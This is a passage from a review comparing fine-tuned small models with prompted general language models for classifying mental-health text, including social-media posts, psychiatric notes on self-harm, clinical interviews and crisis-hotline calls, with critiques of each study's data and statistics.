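| FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.603 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
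| Alpaca-7B | 0.580 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

On the yes-or-no tasks, GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than the average small model, but Alpaca and FLAN-T5 lowered the large group's average to the level of the small group's. Without GPT-4, the large group would average 0.59, below the small models. The averages support the conclusion that recent small models do better than weak, older models two or three times their size.

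The small models did better when the prompt included examples. Phi-3's score on stress rose from 0.66 to 0.81, and Phi-3.5 reached 0.80, against 0.78 for GPT-4. GPT-4 stayed ahead on the other two tasks in this part of the study, scoring 0.75 to 0.71 on depression and 0.50 to 0.43 on depression severity. Phi-3's three-point lead on stress, measured on 715 posts, could be due to chance, and a paired test is not possible because Jia and colleagues did not run GPT-4 themselves.

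Jia and colleagues credit their GPT-4 scores to Xu and colleagues, but the numbers do not match. For zero-shot GPT-4, Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy of 0.644 on suicidal thoughts and 0.700 on stress, while Jia and colleagues list 0.80 and 0.78, which they present as macro-F1. The two labels are almost equally common in both test sets, and in that case macro-F1 cannot be noticeably higher than balanced accuracy, so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same GPT-4 answers.

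For each of the three larger models on each of the three tasks, Jia and colleagues' score with examples equals their own zero-shot F1 plus the gain in balanced accuracy that Xu and colleagues reported. For instance, Alpaca's score on depression severity is 0.28 plus 0.197, which rounds to 0.48. These sums are not valid as either F1 or balanced accuracy, because they add a gain in one measure to a score in the other.

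It is unclear whether these problems favour the small models or GPT-4. If Xu and colleagues' lower figures are right, Phi-3.5 tied with GPT-4 on stress and beat it on suicidal thoughts, even without examples. *Beyond Scale* is therefore poor evidence both for the claim in its title and for the opposite claim that GPT-4 was well ahead. To settle the question, someone would need to run all the models on the same posts and score them the same way.

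### Two hundred shared posts

*Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Mental Health Text Classification* (Kapizov and Kumar, 2026) reports a small comparison of a fine-tuned model with two general ones. Kapizov and Kumar used LoRA to fine-tune SmolLM2, a generative model with 1.7 billion parameters, on two Reddit datasets. In SWMH, the task is to identify which of five forums a post came from. Dreaddit has 2,838 training posts that human annotators marked as stressed or not. Kapizov and Kumar then tested SmolLM2, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the same 200 randomly chosen posts from each test set. The two OpenAI models received a list of the permitted labels but no examples.

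| Correct out of 200 | SmolLM2, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWMH, five forums | 132 (66.0%) | 125 (62.5%) | 126 (63.0%) |
| Dreaddit, stress | 160 (80.0%) | 130 (65.0%) | 135 (67.5%) |

The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n posts is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). SmolLM2 scored 66% on 200 SWMH posts, which gives a margin of 6.6 points, so its true accuracy on similar posts could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 73%. McNemar's test gave p-values of 0.40 and 0.43 for its lead over the two OpenAI models, so gaps this large would often arise by chance even if the models were equally accurate. On Dreaddit, both p-values were below 0.001, so its lead there is unlikely to be due to chance.

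A sample of 200 posts was too small to detect a modest advantage on SWMH. The p-value implies that exactly one of the two models, SmolLM2 or GPT-4o-mini, was correct on about 50 of the posts. With that much disagreement, one model would have needed to lead by about 15 posts, or 7.5 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant. The full SWMH test set has 10,883 posts, enough to detect a gap of three or four points, but Kapizov and Kumar considered it too expensive to run the OpenAI models on all of them.

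*Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Mental Health Text Classification* reports different results on its journal abstract page and in its PDF. The abstract page gives SmolLM2 70.5% on the SWMH sample, against 60.0% and 64.5% for the OpenAI models, and 72.3% on the full SWMH test set. The PDF gives SmolLM2 66.0% on the sample and 70.6% on the full set. The PDF appears to be the later version, since it refers to a "current revision" and an "earlier analysis" and adds the significance tests, so its figures are preferable. Compared with the abstract page, it gives SmolLM2 nine fewer correct answers out of 200 on SWMH and nine more on Dreaddit. The abstract page's claim that SmolLM2 outperformed both OpenAI models on both datasets no longer holds for SWMH.

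Kapizov and Kumar reported that SmolLM2 had a weighted F1 of 70.7% on SWMH and 80.5% on Dreaddit, using the full test sets. They did not test an encoder, but MentalRoBERTa's 2021 results were slightly higher, at 72.2% and 81.8%, although SmolLM2 has about 15 times as many parameters. A team with thousands of labelled posts would have gained nothing on these datasets by choosing the larger specialised model.

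### What an inferred label measures

An inferred label records something that tends to accompany a condition. The SWMH labels, for example, record which subreddit a person posted in. If someone writes in r/depression about panic attacks before an exam, the label is "depression", and a model that answers "anxiety" is marked wrong, even if a clinician would also say "anxiety".

A fine-tuned model gains from this because it learns the labelling rule from thousands of examples, including what people tend to write in each forum and habits that have nothing to do with illness. A prompted model is given only the five category names and has to infer what they stand for. The comparison therefore tests knowledge of the dataset as much as understanding of the post.

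Even after training, SmolLM2 often assigned SWMH posts to the wrong forum. It identified only 57% of the r/depression posts, and of the posts it assigned to r/offmychest, a forum for confessions of any kind, 52% came from there. People with similar troubles post in different forums, and the text may not reveal which one they chose. This helps explain why SmolLM2's lead over the prompted models was so small.

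Labels that follow from particular words are far easier to learn. AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas (2026), in *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, used 14,983 tweets in six categories: postpartum, major, bipolar, psychotic and atypical depression, and no depression. They fine-tuned nine encoders with LoRA and prompted five local general models with one example per category, taking a majority vote over five runs. On a test set of about 2,250 tweets, all nine encoders reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.938, and the best, RoBERTa-large, reached 0.957. The best prompted models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both reached 0.765.

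None of the prompted models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the result does not apply to frontier models. AlSaad and colleagues also put more effort into the encoders. They added a term to the encoders' training objective that specifically discouraged confusing bipolar depression with atypical depression or no depression, but kept the prompt fixed for the other models.

The tweets come from *Multi Class Depression Detection Through Tweets using Artificial Intelligence* (Nusrat, Shahzad and Jamal, 2024), which describes the labelling inconsistently. The abstract mentions "lexicon labeling", which suggests that a keyword list assigned the labels. According to the methods section, the researchers used a list of phrases for each category to find tweets, then read each tweet in full to label it, and a psychiatrist verified the dataset. Even if people assigned the labels, the search phrases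 affect the task. Searches for postpartum depression used phrases such as "I have postpartum depression", so many tweets in that category contain the label's name.

Without any training, Llama-3-8B found 99% of the postpartum cases and 99% of the psychotic ones. It did badly where the label depended on a convention. Nusrat and colleagues counted a tweet as depressed only if the writer was describing their own illness, so a tweet about a relative with bipolar disorder belongs under "no depression". Nothing in AlSaad and colleagues' description of the prompt suggests that the models were told this. Llama labelled 149 of the 562 "no depression" tweets as bipolar, while RoBERTa-large made that mistake with 8. The search terms for atypical depression included "hypersomnia", "weight gain" and "feeling worthless", which don't name the category, and Llama labelled 170 of the 347 atypical tweets as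 bipolar.

Nusrat and colleagues had already reached 94.7% accuracy on a 14,317-tweet version of the collection with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, while RoBERTa-large reached 95.4% in the later study. The test sets differ, and the random forest was weaker on the harder categories, where its average F1 was about 0.92. Still, a much simpler method came close to RoBERTa-large, so the dataset is not a demanding test of language understanding. AlSaad and colleagues caution that the labels are proxies and that the encoders may have learned the dataset's vocabulary rather than the difference between subtypes.

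### A word-counting classifier against GPT-4o-mini

*Comparing traditional natural language processing and large language models for mental health* (Kallstenius, Capusan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking win for a simple model. The study used 52,681 English texts from a public collection that merges several others. The texts were labelled as normal, depression, suicidal, anxiety, stress, bipolar disorder or personality disorder. These labels reflect what writers said about themselves or what someone inferred, and no clinician confirmed them.

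The simplest model represents each text by how often it contains each of up to 10,000 words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer ones. A support vector machine, a standard method from the 1990s, then uses only these weighted counts to assign the text to a category. This model was 95% accurate, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini with a prompt and 91% after fine-tuning.

The two GPT-4o-mini results are the most informative part of the study, because they differ only in whether the model was trained on labels. Fine-tuning added 26 points. It cut the share of depression texts labelled as suicidal from 32% to 11%, and raised the share of personality-disorder texts correctly identified from 34% to 94%. Since model size was the same in both cases, the gain can be explained by the model learning how this collection uses its seven labels. The same kind of learning probably accounts for much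 of the support vector machine's lead over the prompted model.

The support vector machine's four-point lead over the fine-tuned model is less secure. Kallstenius and colleagues tested the support vector machine on 20% of the data and the fine-tuned model on 10%, so the two did not label the same set of texts. With roughly 10,500 and 5,300 texts in the test sets, chance is unlikely to explain the lead. Leakage of test texts into the training data is a more likely explanation. The researchers enlarged the dataset by translating texts into French and back, which produces near-copies, and they do not report keeping the copies of test texts out of the training data. A classifier that counts words would benefit directly from having seen a near-copy.

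Some sources in the merged collection deal with a single subject, such as stress or suicidal tweets, so a text's label partly depends on its source. The classifier could therefore also be using differences in length, style or topic between the sources to predict the label. Kallstenius and colleagues did not test for this, for example by holding out an entire source. Until someone does, the 95% is best read as an upper limit on what the classifier would achieve elsewhere.

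### Human labels also follow rules

Fine-tuned models also outperform general models on human-labelled posts, by a wide margin on Dreaddit. Part of the reason is that annotators apply a rule that the prompt leaves out. Xu and colleagues describe a Dreaddit post whose writer calmly explains that they get nervous before job interviews and asks what others think. The annotators marked the writer as not stressed, but GPT-4 answered "yes" because the post mentions anxiety. The prompt asked whether the poster was stressed but didn't specify whether that meant now or in general. A fine-tuned model can learn from the annotators' labels how they usually interpret the question.

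In such cases, a better prompt that includes the written annotation guide, with its definitions and borderline cases, might close part of the gap. The researcher could check the result on a few hundred labelled posts kept apart from the test set. None of the comparisons above used this method. Their results for prompted models come from short instructions, so they understate what the models could do with the same information as the annotators.

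### Posts from an unfamiliar source

A model fine-tuned on one dataset can do badly on another. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on one dataset at a time. The version trained on Dreaddit scored 0.823 on Dreaddit's stress task. The version trained on the dataset about suicidal thoughts scored 0.468 on the same task, worse than Alpaca's 0.593 without fine-tuning. On the five-level suicide-risk task, the versions trained on each of the other three datasets all scored 0.156, compared with 0.232 without fine-tuning. The identical scores suggest that these three models gave nearly the same answer for every user.

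Training on all four collections together worked better. The next table shows how the resulting models scored on three human-labelled datasets that Xu and colleagues had kept out of training. The scores are again balanced accuracy, and those for the two untrained models come from their best prompt.

| Dataset and question | Test set | Fine-tuned Alpaca | Fine-tuned FLAN-T5 | Llama 2, 70B, prompted | GPT-4, prompted |
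|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Sam, depression | 3,245 Reddit posts | 0.604 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.511 |
| Twt-60Users, depression | 8,135 tweets | 0.718 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.566 |
| SAD, stress | 6,185 short messages | 0.819 | 0.779 | 0.704 | 0.854 |

The fine-tuned models kept some of their advantage, but it was no longer consistent. GPT-4 did best on SAD, for which paid writers composed short messages about everyday stress. On the tweets, Llama 2 without fine-tuning matched the better of the two fine-tuned models. Xu and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence that training on varied tasks helps a model generalise. Both fine-tuned models improved on their original versions on all three datasets, which supports that conclusion. The comparisons with GPT-4 on SAD and Llama 2 on the tweets support it less well.

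Every model did poorly on Red-Sam, even though it consists of Reddit posts and uses the same depression question as one of the training tasks. Fine-tuned Alpaca fell from 0.775 on that task's test set to 0.604 on Red-Sam, and GPT-4 fell from about 0.72 to 0.511, barely better than guessing. Annotators had marked about 74% of the Red-Sam posts as depressed, compared with about 28% in the other test set. Either the posts differ greatly or the two groups of annotators used very different thresholds for depression. A fine-tuned model still applies the threshold from its training data, and a prompted model has to infer the new one.

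R and colleagues also reported strong results for the AutoML classifier on its own test data, but it agreed with the human raters on only 68% of the 50 held-out posts. From the errors, they judged that AutoML relied more on individual words, while PaLM 2 more often gave answers that fitted the whole story. Relying on individual words could plausibly make a classifier fail on new text, but the sample is too small to establish this, because the margin of error around 68% is 13 points either way.

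The new posts in that study also came from the same collection as the training data. The researchers had used keywords to find candidate posts and excluded any that described several competing causes of distress. Posts that a service receives from the public would include many such cases, so both models would probably do worse on them.

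## Comparing the models on clinical notes, interviews and crisis calls

On social-media posts, small fine-tuned models won nearly every comparison, partly because they learned how each dataset tended to be labelled. Labels from clinicians or trained experts make a better test, and in the few studies that have them, the small models' large lead mostly disappears. A prompted general model beat RoBERTa on a complicated task using psychiatric notes and did slightly worse on a simplified version. On crisis calls, prompted models matched a trained classifier. RoBERTa scored higher on two of three diagnoses from interviews, but the researchers apparently tested the models on different people.

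*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* reviews 41 papers, of which only 13 (31.7%) checked models against clinicians' assessments using real patient data. Most of the rest relied on exam questions, written case descriptions or social-media posts. The review excluded preprints and journals outside the top quarter of their field, so the share in the wider literature could be higher or lower. It also includes 13 papers that used fine-tuned models, nine of which are among the 13 that made the clinician comparison.

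Only one of the 13 clinically checked papers lists both GPT-4 and a BERT-type encoder among its models. In one of the others, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 at picking out symptoms from psychiatric interviews. In another, fine-tuned encoders beat the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at triaging patients of the English health service when computing power was limited. Fine-tuning can therefore still help when clinicians supply the labels. The studies below come closer to showing whether a small encoder can beat a strong general model.

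### Self-harm in psychiatric notes

Kormilitzin and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons, the Oxford self-harm study, which compared RoBERTa with Gemma3-27b. They started with 5.2 million notes on 43,791 patients and drew 1,000 patients at random. Gemma3-4b, a smaller version of Gemma3-27b, then picked out 11,655 notes that might mention self-harm. The annotators couldn't read that many, so the researchers took a random sample of 1,352 notes, which came from 628 patients.

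Two experts labelled the notes, one with over 30 years' experience of coding self-harm from hospital records and the other with more than 15 years' experience of studying self-harm. They marked whether each note described an act of self-harm and, if so, whether it was recent (within 90 days), historical (earlier) or of unknown timing. On 160 notes that both labelled independently, their agreement was 0.86 for whether self-harm had happened and 0.71 for when, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Since experts disagree about timing fairly often, no model could be expected to score close to 1 on it.

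The researchers used 1,084 notes for training and 268 for testing, with no patient in both sets. They wrote Gemma's prompt using 542 of the training notes and checked it on the other 542. The prompt defined self-harm, excluded thoughts, plans and threats, gave guidance on ambiguous cases, and split the task into identifying self-harm and then its timing. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on the first 542 notes and another on all 1,084. They treat the 542-note version as the like-for-like comparison, but the 1,084-note version is arguably fairer because Gemma's prompt also depended on the other 542 notes, at least as a check. The table gives F1 scores on the 268 test notes.

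| Label | RoBERTa, 542 notes | RoBERTa, 1,084 notes | Gemma3-27b, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm absent | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm present | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recent | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Historical | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Unknown timing | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Weighted average | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

In the abstract, the researchers give RoBERTa's weighted F1 as 0.85, but in the detailed results 0.85 is its precision and its F1 is 0.83. Gemma therefore led by five points, not three.

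Most of the difference came from the rare timing labels. Only 90 of the 1,352 notes described historical self-harm and 77 described self-harm of unknown timing, leaving about 18 and 15 in the test set. Gemma found roughly half of the historical notes, while the better RoBERTa model found about two. With so few notes, the exact scores are very uncertain (the 95% interval for Gemma's score of 0.51 runs from 0.27 to 0.68), but RoBERTa clearly failed on notes of unknown timing, as it never identified one correctly.

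RoBERTa and Gemma are closer on the recent label than their F1 scores suggest. The better RoBERTa model found 86% of the 51 recent cases in the test set and Gemma found 75%, but RoBERTa also raised about 22 false alarms to Gemma's 7. One likely reason is that RoBERTa had learned to label most self-harm as recent, the most common timing, and so labelled historical cases as recent too.

### The reversal on a simpler question

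Kormilitzin and colleagues then reduced the task to one question, whether the note described recent self-harm. RoBERTa scored an F1 of 0.81 on the recent cases and Gemma scored 0.74. Each model raised about 11 false alarms, but RoBERTa found about 42 of the 51 cases and Gemma found about 37. A difference of five cases is weak evidence that RoBERTa is better, because even if it had found every case that Gemma found and five more, a McNemar test on those cases would give a p-value of 0.06.

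The comparison was also uneven. The researchers retrained RoBERTa from scratch for the new question, but they kept Gemma's five-label prompt and used a short program to convert its answers to yes or no. Gemma might have done better with a prompt written for the single question, and the development notes needed to write one were already available. The result shows that RoBERTa benefits from training on the exact question of interest, but it is weaker evidence of how well Gemma could answer that question.

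Gemma's F1 for recent self-harm is 0.79 in the five-label results but 0.74 in the yes-or-no results, although the prompt was the same. The conversion to yes-or-no labels kept only notes that Gemma had marked as both "present" and "recent", so it could remove false alarms but not add any, yet they rose from about 7 to about 11. The yes-or-no results also cover 252 notes rather than 268. The two scores must come from different runs or different sets of notes, so a gap of a few points between the models on this task deserves little weight.

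Gemma3-4b selected the notes for annotation, which could also favour the Gemma models. If Gemma models tend to miss the same kinds of notes, the annotators never saw them. Kormilitzin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that RoBERTa's narrow win on the yes-or-no task would be surprising if the bias were strong. They also point out that the selection removed easy notes, such as administrative ones. The annotations support this second point. The experts confirmed self-harm in at most 419 of the 1,352 notes, so more than two-thirds of the notes Gemma3-4b selected were near misses.

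Gemma sometimes mistook standard risk-assessment wording for a report of actual self-harm, and missed brief mentions of it in long accounts of a patient's life. It treated phrases such as "a few weeks ago" as not recent, and sometimes ignored an explicit earlier date when a note expressed current concern. According to the researchers, many of the notes it got wrong were ambiguous enough that the experts had to deliberate too.

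### Diagnoses from interviews

In the Oxford study, the answer was written somewhere in the note. Predicting a diagnosis from an interview is harder because the speaker may never mention a symptom. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 553 American adults who had taken part in studies of stressful life events at Kent State University. Each person answered the same five questions about the previous day, a difficult experience, how they coped with it, another unpleasant event and a happy one. The transcripts averaged about 2,955 words.

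The diagnoses came from the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, a standard interview in which a clinician works through the official criteria for each disorder, so the labels are some of the strongest in this field. Roughly 15% of the participants had depression, 23% post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 27% an anxiety disorder.

The researchers tested two general models, GPT-4.1 Mini (a small OpenAI model) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with a prompt that contained no examples. It asked for a yes or no and said, "Do not include any reasoning or explanation." They also fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA on transcripts from 80% of the participants. RoBERTa could not take a whole transcript, so they split each one into overlapping pieces. They then combined RoBERTa's numbers for the pieces into one list and trained a small classifier on it. Each table cell gives recall, then F1.

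| Disorder | GPT-4.1 Mini | Llama 3, 8B | RoBERTa with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.38 |
| PTSD | 0.19 / 0.32 | 0.96 / 0.39 | 0.64 / 0.45 |
| Anxiety | unclear / 0.31 | 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.56 |

GPT-4.1 Mini's recall for anxiety is unclear because the paper reports the same recall (0.284) and accuracy (0.865) for anxiety as for depression. The two figures cannot both be correct for anxiety. Since 27% of the sample had anxiety, a model that missed 72% of those people would misclassify at least 19% of the sample, so its accuracy could not exceed 81%.

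On the reported scores, RoBERTa was the best of the three for PTSD and anxiety and tied with GPT-4.1 Mini on depression. However, the scores do not seem to come from the same people. GPT-4.1 Mini's recall of 0.284 for depression is 23 of the 81 people with depression in the whole sample. RoBERTa's 0.786 is 11 out of 14, and all of its scores in the table fit a test group of exactly 100 people. A fifth of the full sample of 553 would be 111, which fits the scores of a Llama model the researchers fine-tuned. Testing a prompted model on everyone is legitimate because none of the sample was used to train it. But using different groups rules out a paired test and distorts the comparison of F1 scores, which depend on how common a disorder is. In RoBERTa's group of 100, 33 people had an anxiety disorder and 14 had PTSD.

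GPT-4.1 Mini and RoBERTa tied on depression but made very different errors. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4.1 Mini wrongly flagged about 17 of the 472 people without depression, or 4%. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 33 of 86, or 38%, but found far more of the true cases. Neither is better in general, and the choice depends on whether a service wants few false alarms or few missed cases. Llama was of little use for either purpose, because it flagged about 500 of the 553 people.

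RoBERTa's results also look inflated, because Zhu and colleagues seem to have chosen its LoRA rank, a technical setting, using the test scores. They describe only a training set and a test set, and their main results use the rank with the highest F1 for each disorder, which is 32 for depression and 16 for the others. Recall for depression is too unstable to rely on, since the model identified 12 of the 14 people with depression at rank 8, 4 at rank 16 and 11 at rank 32.

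The abstract reports up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall for PTSD, but no single model achieved both. A classifier built on an untuned version of RoBERTa reached 89% accuracy but found only 4 of 14 cases. Answering "no" every time would have been 86% accurate on the same 100 people. Llama reached 98% recall but was only 25% accurate.

Forbidding the models to reason could have lowered their accuracy, but a follow-up suggests that it made little difference. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave the same group's interviews to five general models and had each write a short rationale before answering. GPT-4.1 Mini was 86% accurate on depression and 81% on PTSD, almost the same as before, and 72% accurate on anxiety. None of the other models, including the newer GPT-5 Mini, beat it on any of these disorders. Always answering "no" would have been 85%, 77% and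 73% accurate, respectively. The follow-up did not include RoBERTa, and neither study tested a full-size frontier model.

None of these models could reliably diagnose people from such interviews. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms, so the text may often have lacked the evidence needed for a diagnosis, which would limit any model, specialised or general.

### Crisis calls

Callers to a crisis line talk about their distress directly, which should make the task easier. In *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, Rao, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied 1,057 calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, China. They took all 526 high-risk calls from 2022 and 2023 that met their criteria and matched them with a similar number of other calls. For each caller, the models gave yes-or-no answers on depression, suicidal thoughts, a suicide plan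 and high risk.

Operators trained in assessing suicide risk labelled the calls, filling in a standard form after each one. A caller counted as high risk if they had suicidal thoughts and either a specific plan or at least five points on a list of risk factors. The researchers trained their models on calls from 2022 and tested them on calls from 2023, which is sensible because a working system would also have to handle later calls than those it learned from.

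In their best trained model, an OpenAI model turned each transcript into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network predicted the four labels from that list. The researchers trained only the network. They also built a version that used a Chinese RoBERTa to produce the embeddings, again without fine-tuning it, and it did worse on all four labels. The study therefore doesn't compare a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a general model.

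Rao and colleagues also prompted several general models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the high-risk question, GPT-4o was 82.7% accurate, the trained classifier 80.3% and DeepSeek-R1 80.1%. The confidence intervals for these figures are at most about two points wide, but they cover only the variation between repeated training runs or prompts. They leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of callers. With roughly 530 test calls, that alone is about 3.4 points either way, so the three models were effectively level.

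Suicide plans were the exception. The trained classifier had an F1 of only 59% at identifying them, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4-turbo all did significantly better by the researchers' tests. The classifier had plenty of examples, since 373 of the 1,057 callers had a plan. But a plan may take up only a sentence or two of a long call, and a single list of numbers representing the entire call could easily fail to capture it. The models also received only the caller's side of the conversation. If an operator asked about a plan and the caller said yes, the transcript included only the "yes".

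The general models probably kept up in large part because of their prompts, which included worked examples and a seven-level risk scale that broke the operators' criteria into steps. This gave the models something close to the annotators' own rules, whereas in the social media comparisons they usually got only a short question. The study did not test the same models without the scale, so it cannot show how much the scale contributed.

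Rao and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on just 50 calls, and it identified depressed mood with 74.3% accuracy. This was close to the 75.3% reached by the classifier built on embeddings, which was trained on about ten times as many calls.

*CRADLE Bench* (2025) tests crisis detection using labels from clinicians and covers seven risks, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and child abuse. Fine-tuning models with 14 billion and over 70 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples improved their scores by at most 5.7 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini added 26 points on the merged social-media collection of Kallstenius and colleagues. The smaller gain may be partly due to the training labels, which came from a majority vote of three strong general models. A model trained on such labels mostly learns what general models already recognise and has little chance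 to learn where clinicians would disagree with them.

An older study gives some idea of how well people do at this kind of task. In *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (2024), Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues gave GPT-4 and six senior clinicians the statements, averaging 50 to 60 words, that patients wrote when they signed up for an online mental-health service. From these alone, the clinicians and GPT-4 had to predict whether each patient would report suicidal thoughts with a plan. Their predictions were scored against the patients' own questionnaire answers, not against clinicians' judgements.

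For 140 patients who reported a plan at sign-up and 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts, GPT-4 was 67% accurate and the clinicians 70% on average. GPT-4 found more of the patients with a plan (62% against 53%) and raised more false alarms. When the researchers added whether the patient had attempted suicide before, the clinicians' accuracy rose to 75%. GPT-4's fell to 64%, because it began to say yes far more often. It then found 84% of the patients with a plan. (The abstract says 59%, but only 84% is consistent with the other reported figures.)

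Predicting a plan only for patients who had attempted suicide before would have been right 71% of the time, more often than GPT-4. Of the 140 patients with a plan, 55 had a previous attempt, compared with 14 of the other 200. The study tested no specialised model and used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is mainly of historical interest. It also shows that a few dozen words reveal little, even to experienced psychiatrists.

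### Assigning diagnosis codes

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and staff often have to work out the code from what a clinician has written. This task suits a specialised model because hospitals already have many coded records to train on. In *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) used 79,048 Spanish descriptions of psychiatric diagnoses, to which a panel of experts had assigned one or more of 85 codes, and kept 15% for testing.

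The methods tested ranged from simple word counts to language models. The best was an encoder with 550 million parameters, fine-tuned on the descriptions. It reached a micro-F1 of 0.866 and a macro-F1 of 0.804. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all codes, so common codes dominate it. A small neural network that used only word counts came close, with a micro-F1 of about 0.84.

Counting words worked so well partly because the descriptions name or paraphrase a diagnosis that a clinician has already made, so the model only has to match wording to a code. Some descriptions contained an ICD code, which the researchers replaced with its official name before training. Clinicians also tend to repeat stock phrases. The researchers received the descriptions without patient identifiers, so they could not keep all of a patient's entries in either the training set or the test set. Some test descriptions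 may well be almost identical to training ones, which would raise the scores of every method.

Fine-tuning mostly helped with rare codes. The best model without fine-tuning used the same encoder with fixed parameters and a separate classifier, and scored 0.862 in micro-F1 and 0.757 in macro-F1. Fine-tuning raised micro-F1 by less than 0.005 and macro-F1 by almost 0.05. But the fine-tuned model never correctly assigned four of the 85 codes, three of which had ten examples or fewer.

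Ortega and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter medical version of Llama only to turn text into numbers. They did not prompt any model to choose a code, although the title refers to "Large Language Models". Their results show that a specialised encoder works well for assigning codes, but they did not test whether a current frontier model with the 85 codes in its prompt would do better. The nearest evidence they cite is from general medical coding, where a fine-tuned Llama clearly outperformed an untuned GPT-3.5.

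### Why the winner changed

The number of labelled examples per category explains the Oxford results best. RoBERTa had about 200 training notes on recent self-harm, and on that label it scored within a few points of Gemma or ahead of it. It had about 70 notes on historical self-harm and 60 on unknown timing, and it failed at both. The Kent State study had only about 65 people with depression to train on, and RoBERTa's results changed drastically with the LoRA rank. In these studies an encoder needed roughly one or two hundred examples of a category before it could compete, though this estimate rests on only two small datasets. A prompted general model can work from a definition, so a category's rarity affects it much less.

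Task complexity has its own effect on which model does better. General models did better at judging timing, which requires connecting an event with a date and comparing that date with the date of the note. They also did better at identifying suicide plans, which requires telling a specific plan from a general wish to die. The suicide-plan result is the clearer evidence, because the trained classifier had plenty of examples of that task. Extra reasoning ability helps less when the task is to recognise familiar wording, as in diagnosis coding. Simplifying a question can change which model does better, as it did in Oxford, but the simpler answer may also be less useful. For example, a service that needs to know when a patient last harmed themselves gets little from a model that can only classify the self-harm as recent or not.

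The effect of length is harder to separate from other factors. The diagnosis descriptions suited encoders and even word counts, while the Kent State transcripts were several times longer than RoBERTa's input limit, and splitting them could have lost part of the account. When Zhu and colleagues increased the size of the pieces they gave Llama from 512 to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy on depression rose from 16% to 30% and its recall fell from 95% to 85%. So the way a researcher splits a text can change a model's results considerably, even with the same prompt and the same people. None of the researchers who compared the two kinds of model on notes, interviews or calls used a long-input encoder such as MentalLongformer, which had done well on long collections of posts. It would be the obvious specialised model to try next on interviews and calls.

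## Checking the rare and severe cases

In the Oxford study, RoBERTa failed on the timing labels with the fewest examples. In suicide-risk grading, the rarest category is often the most urgent, so a model with the same weakness can score better on average than another model and still be more dangerous to use.

### Higher accuracy, no severe cases found

MHDash is the clearest example. Psychology experts had labelled the posts behind its 1,000 simulated dialogues by type of concern (such as ideation, behaviour or attempt) and by level of risk. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a version of RoBERTa on 700 of the dialogues, and used 150 for validation and 150 for testing. They gave six general models the same five-example prompt. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

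| | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, type of concern | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy, level of risk | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Severe cases found | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Moderate cases found | 21 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 |

RoBERTa's accuracy on risk comes almost entirely from two levels, "not related" and "moderate". Its recall averaged over all six levels was 0.32, about what a model would get by recognising two levels well and missing the other four. When classifying the type of concern, it identified 34 of 38 cases of ideation but none of the behaviour cases or attempts. The general models each identified half of the attempts, and no model identified more than 44% of the behaviour cases.

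RoBERTa also had the highest Kendall's tau, at 0.66, so a ranking measure would not have revealed the problem either. It probably labelled many severe dialogues "moderate", which keeps them near the top of the ranking. This error might do little harm in a service that responds to both levels the same way, but a service that sends urgent help only for dialogues labelled "severe" would have sent none.

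With only eight severe cases, neither model's recall can be estimated precisely. The 95% interval is 0% to 32% for finding none of the eight and 68% to 100% for finding all of them. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference between RoBERTa and GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-4o's perfect recall is also less impressive than it looks. A program that labelled every dialogue "severe" would find all eight too, and the published results do not report how many dialogues GPT-4o wrongly labelled severe. GPT-4o gave the right risk level to only 40 of the 150 dialogues, and 19 of those were severe or moderate cases, which leaves 21 correct answers among the rest. Since 57% of dialogues are "not related", about 85 in the test set, GPT-4o must have mislabelled at least 64 of those. Some of these labels may have been "no risk" or "unsure", which would not raise an alarm. Answering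 "not related" every time would have been about 57% accurate, roughly twice GPT-4o's score.

The dialogues could favour the general models because GPT-4o wrote them, so it was tested on its own style of expressing distress. It also wrote them to follow an assigned pattern, such as "recovery" or "avoidance", which could make a dialogue milder than the post it came from. However, Zhang and colleagues did not tune their prompt, and a better one might have made the meaning of "not related" clearer to the models.

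### Why a model ignores a rare category

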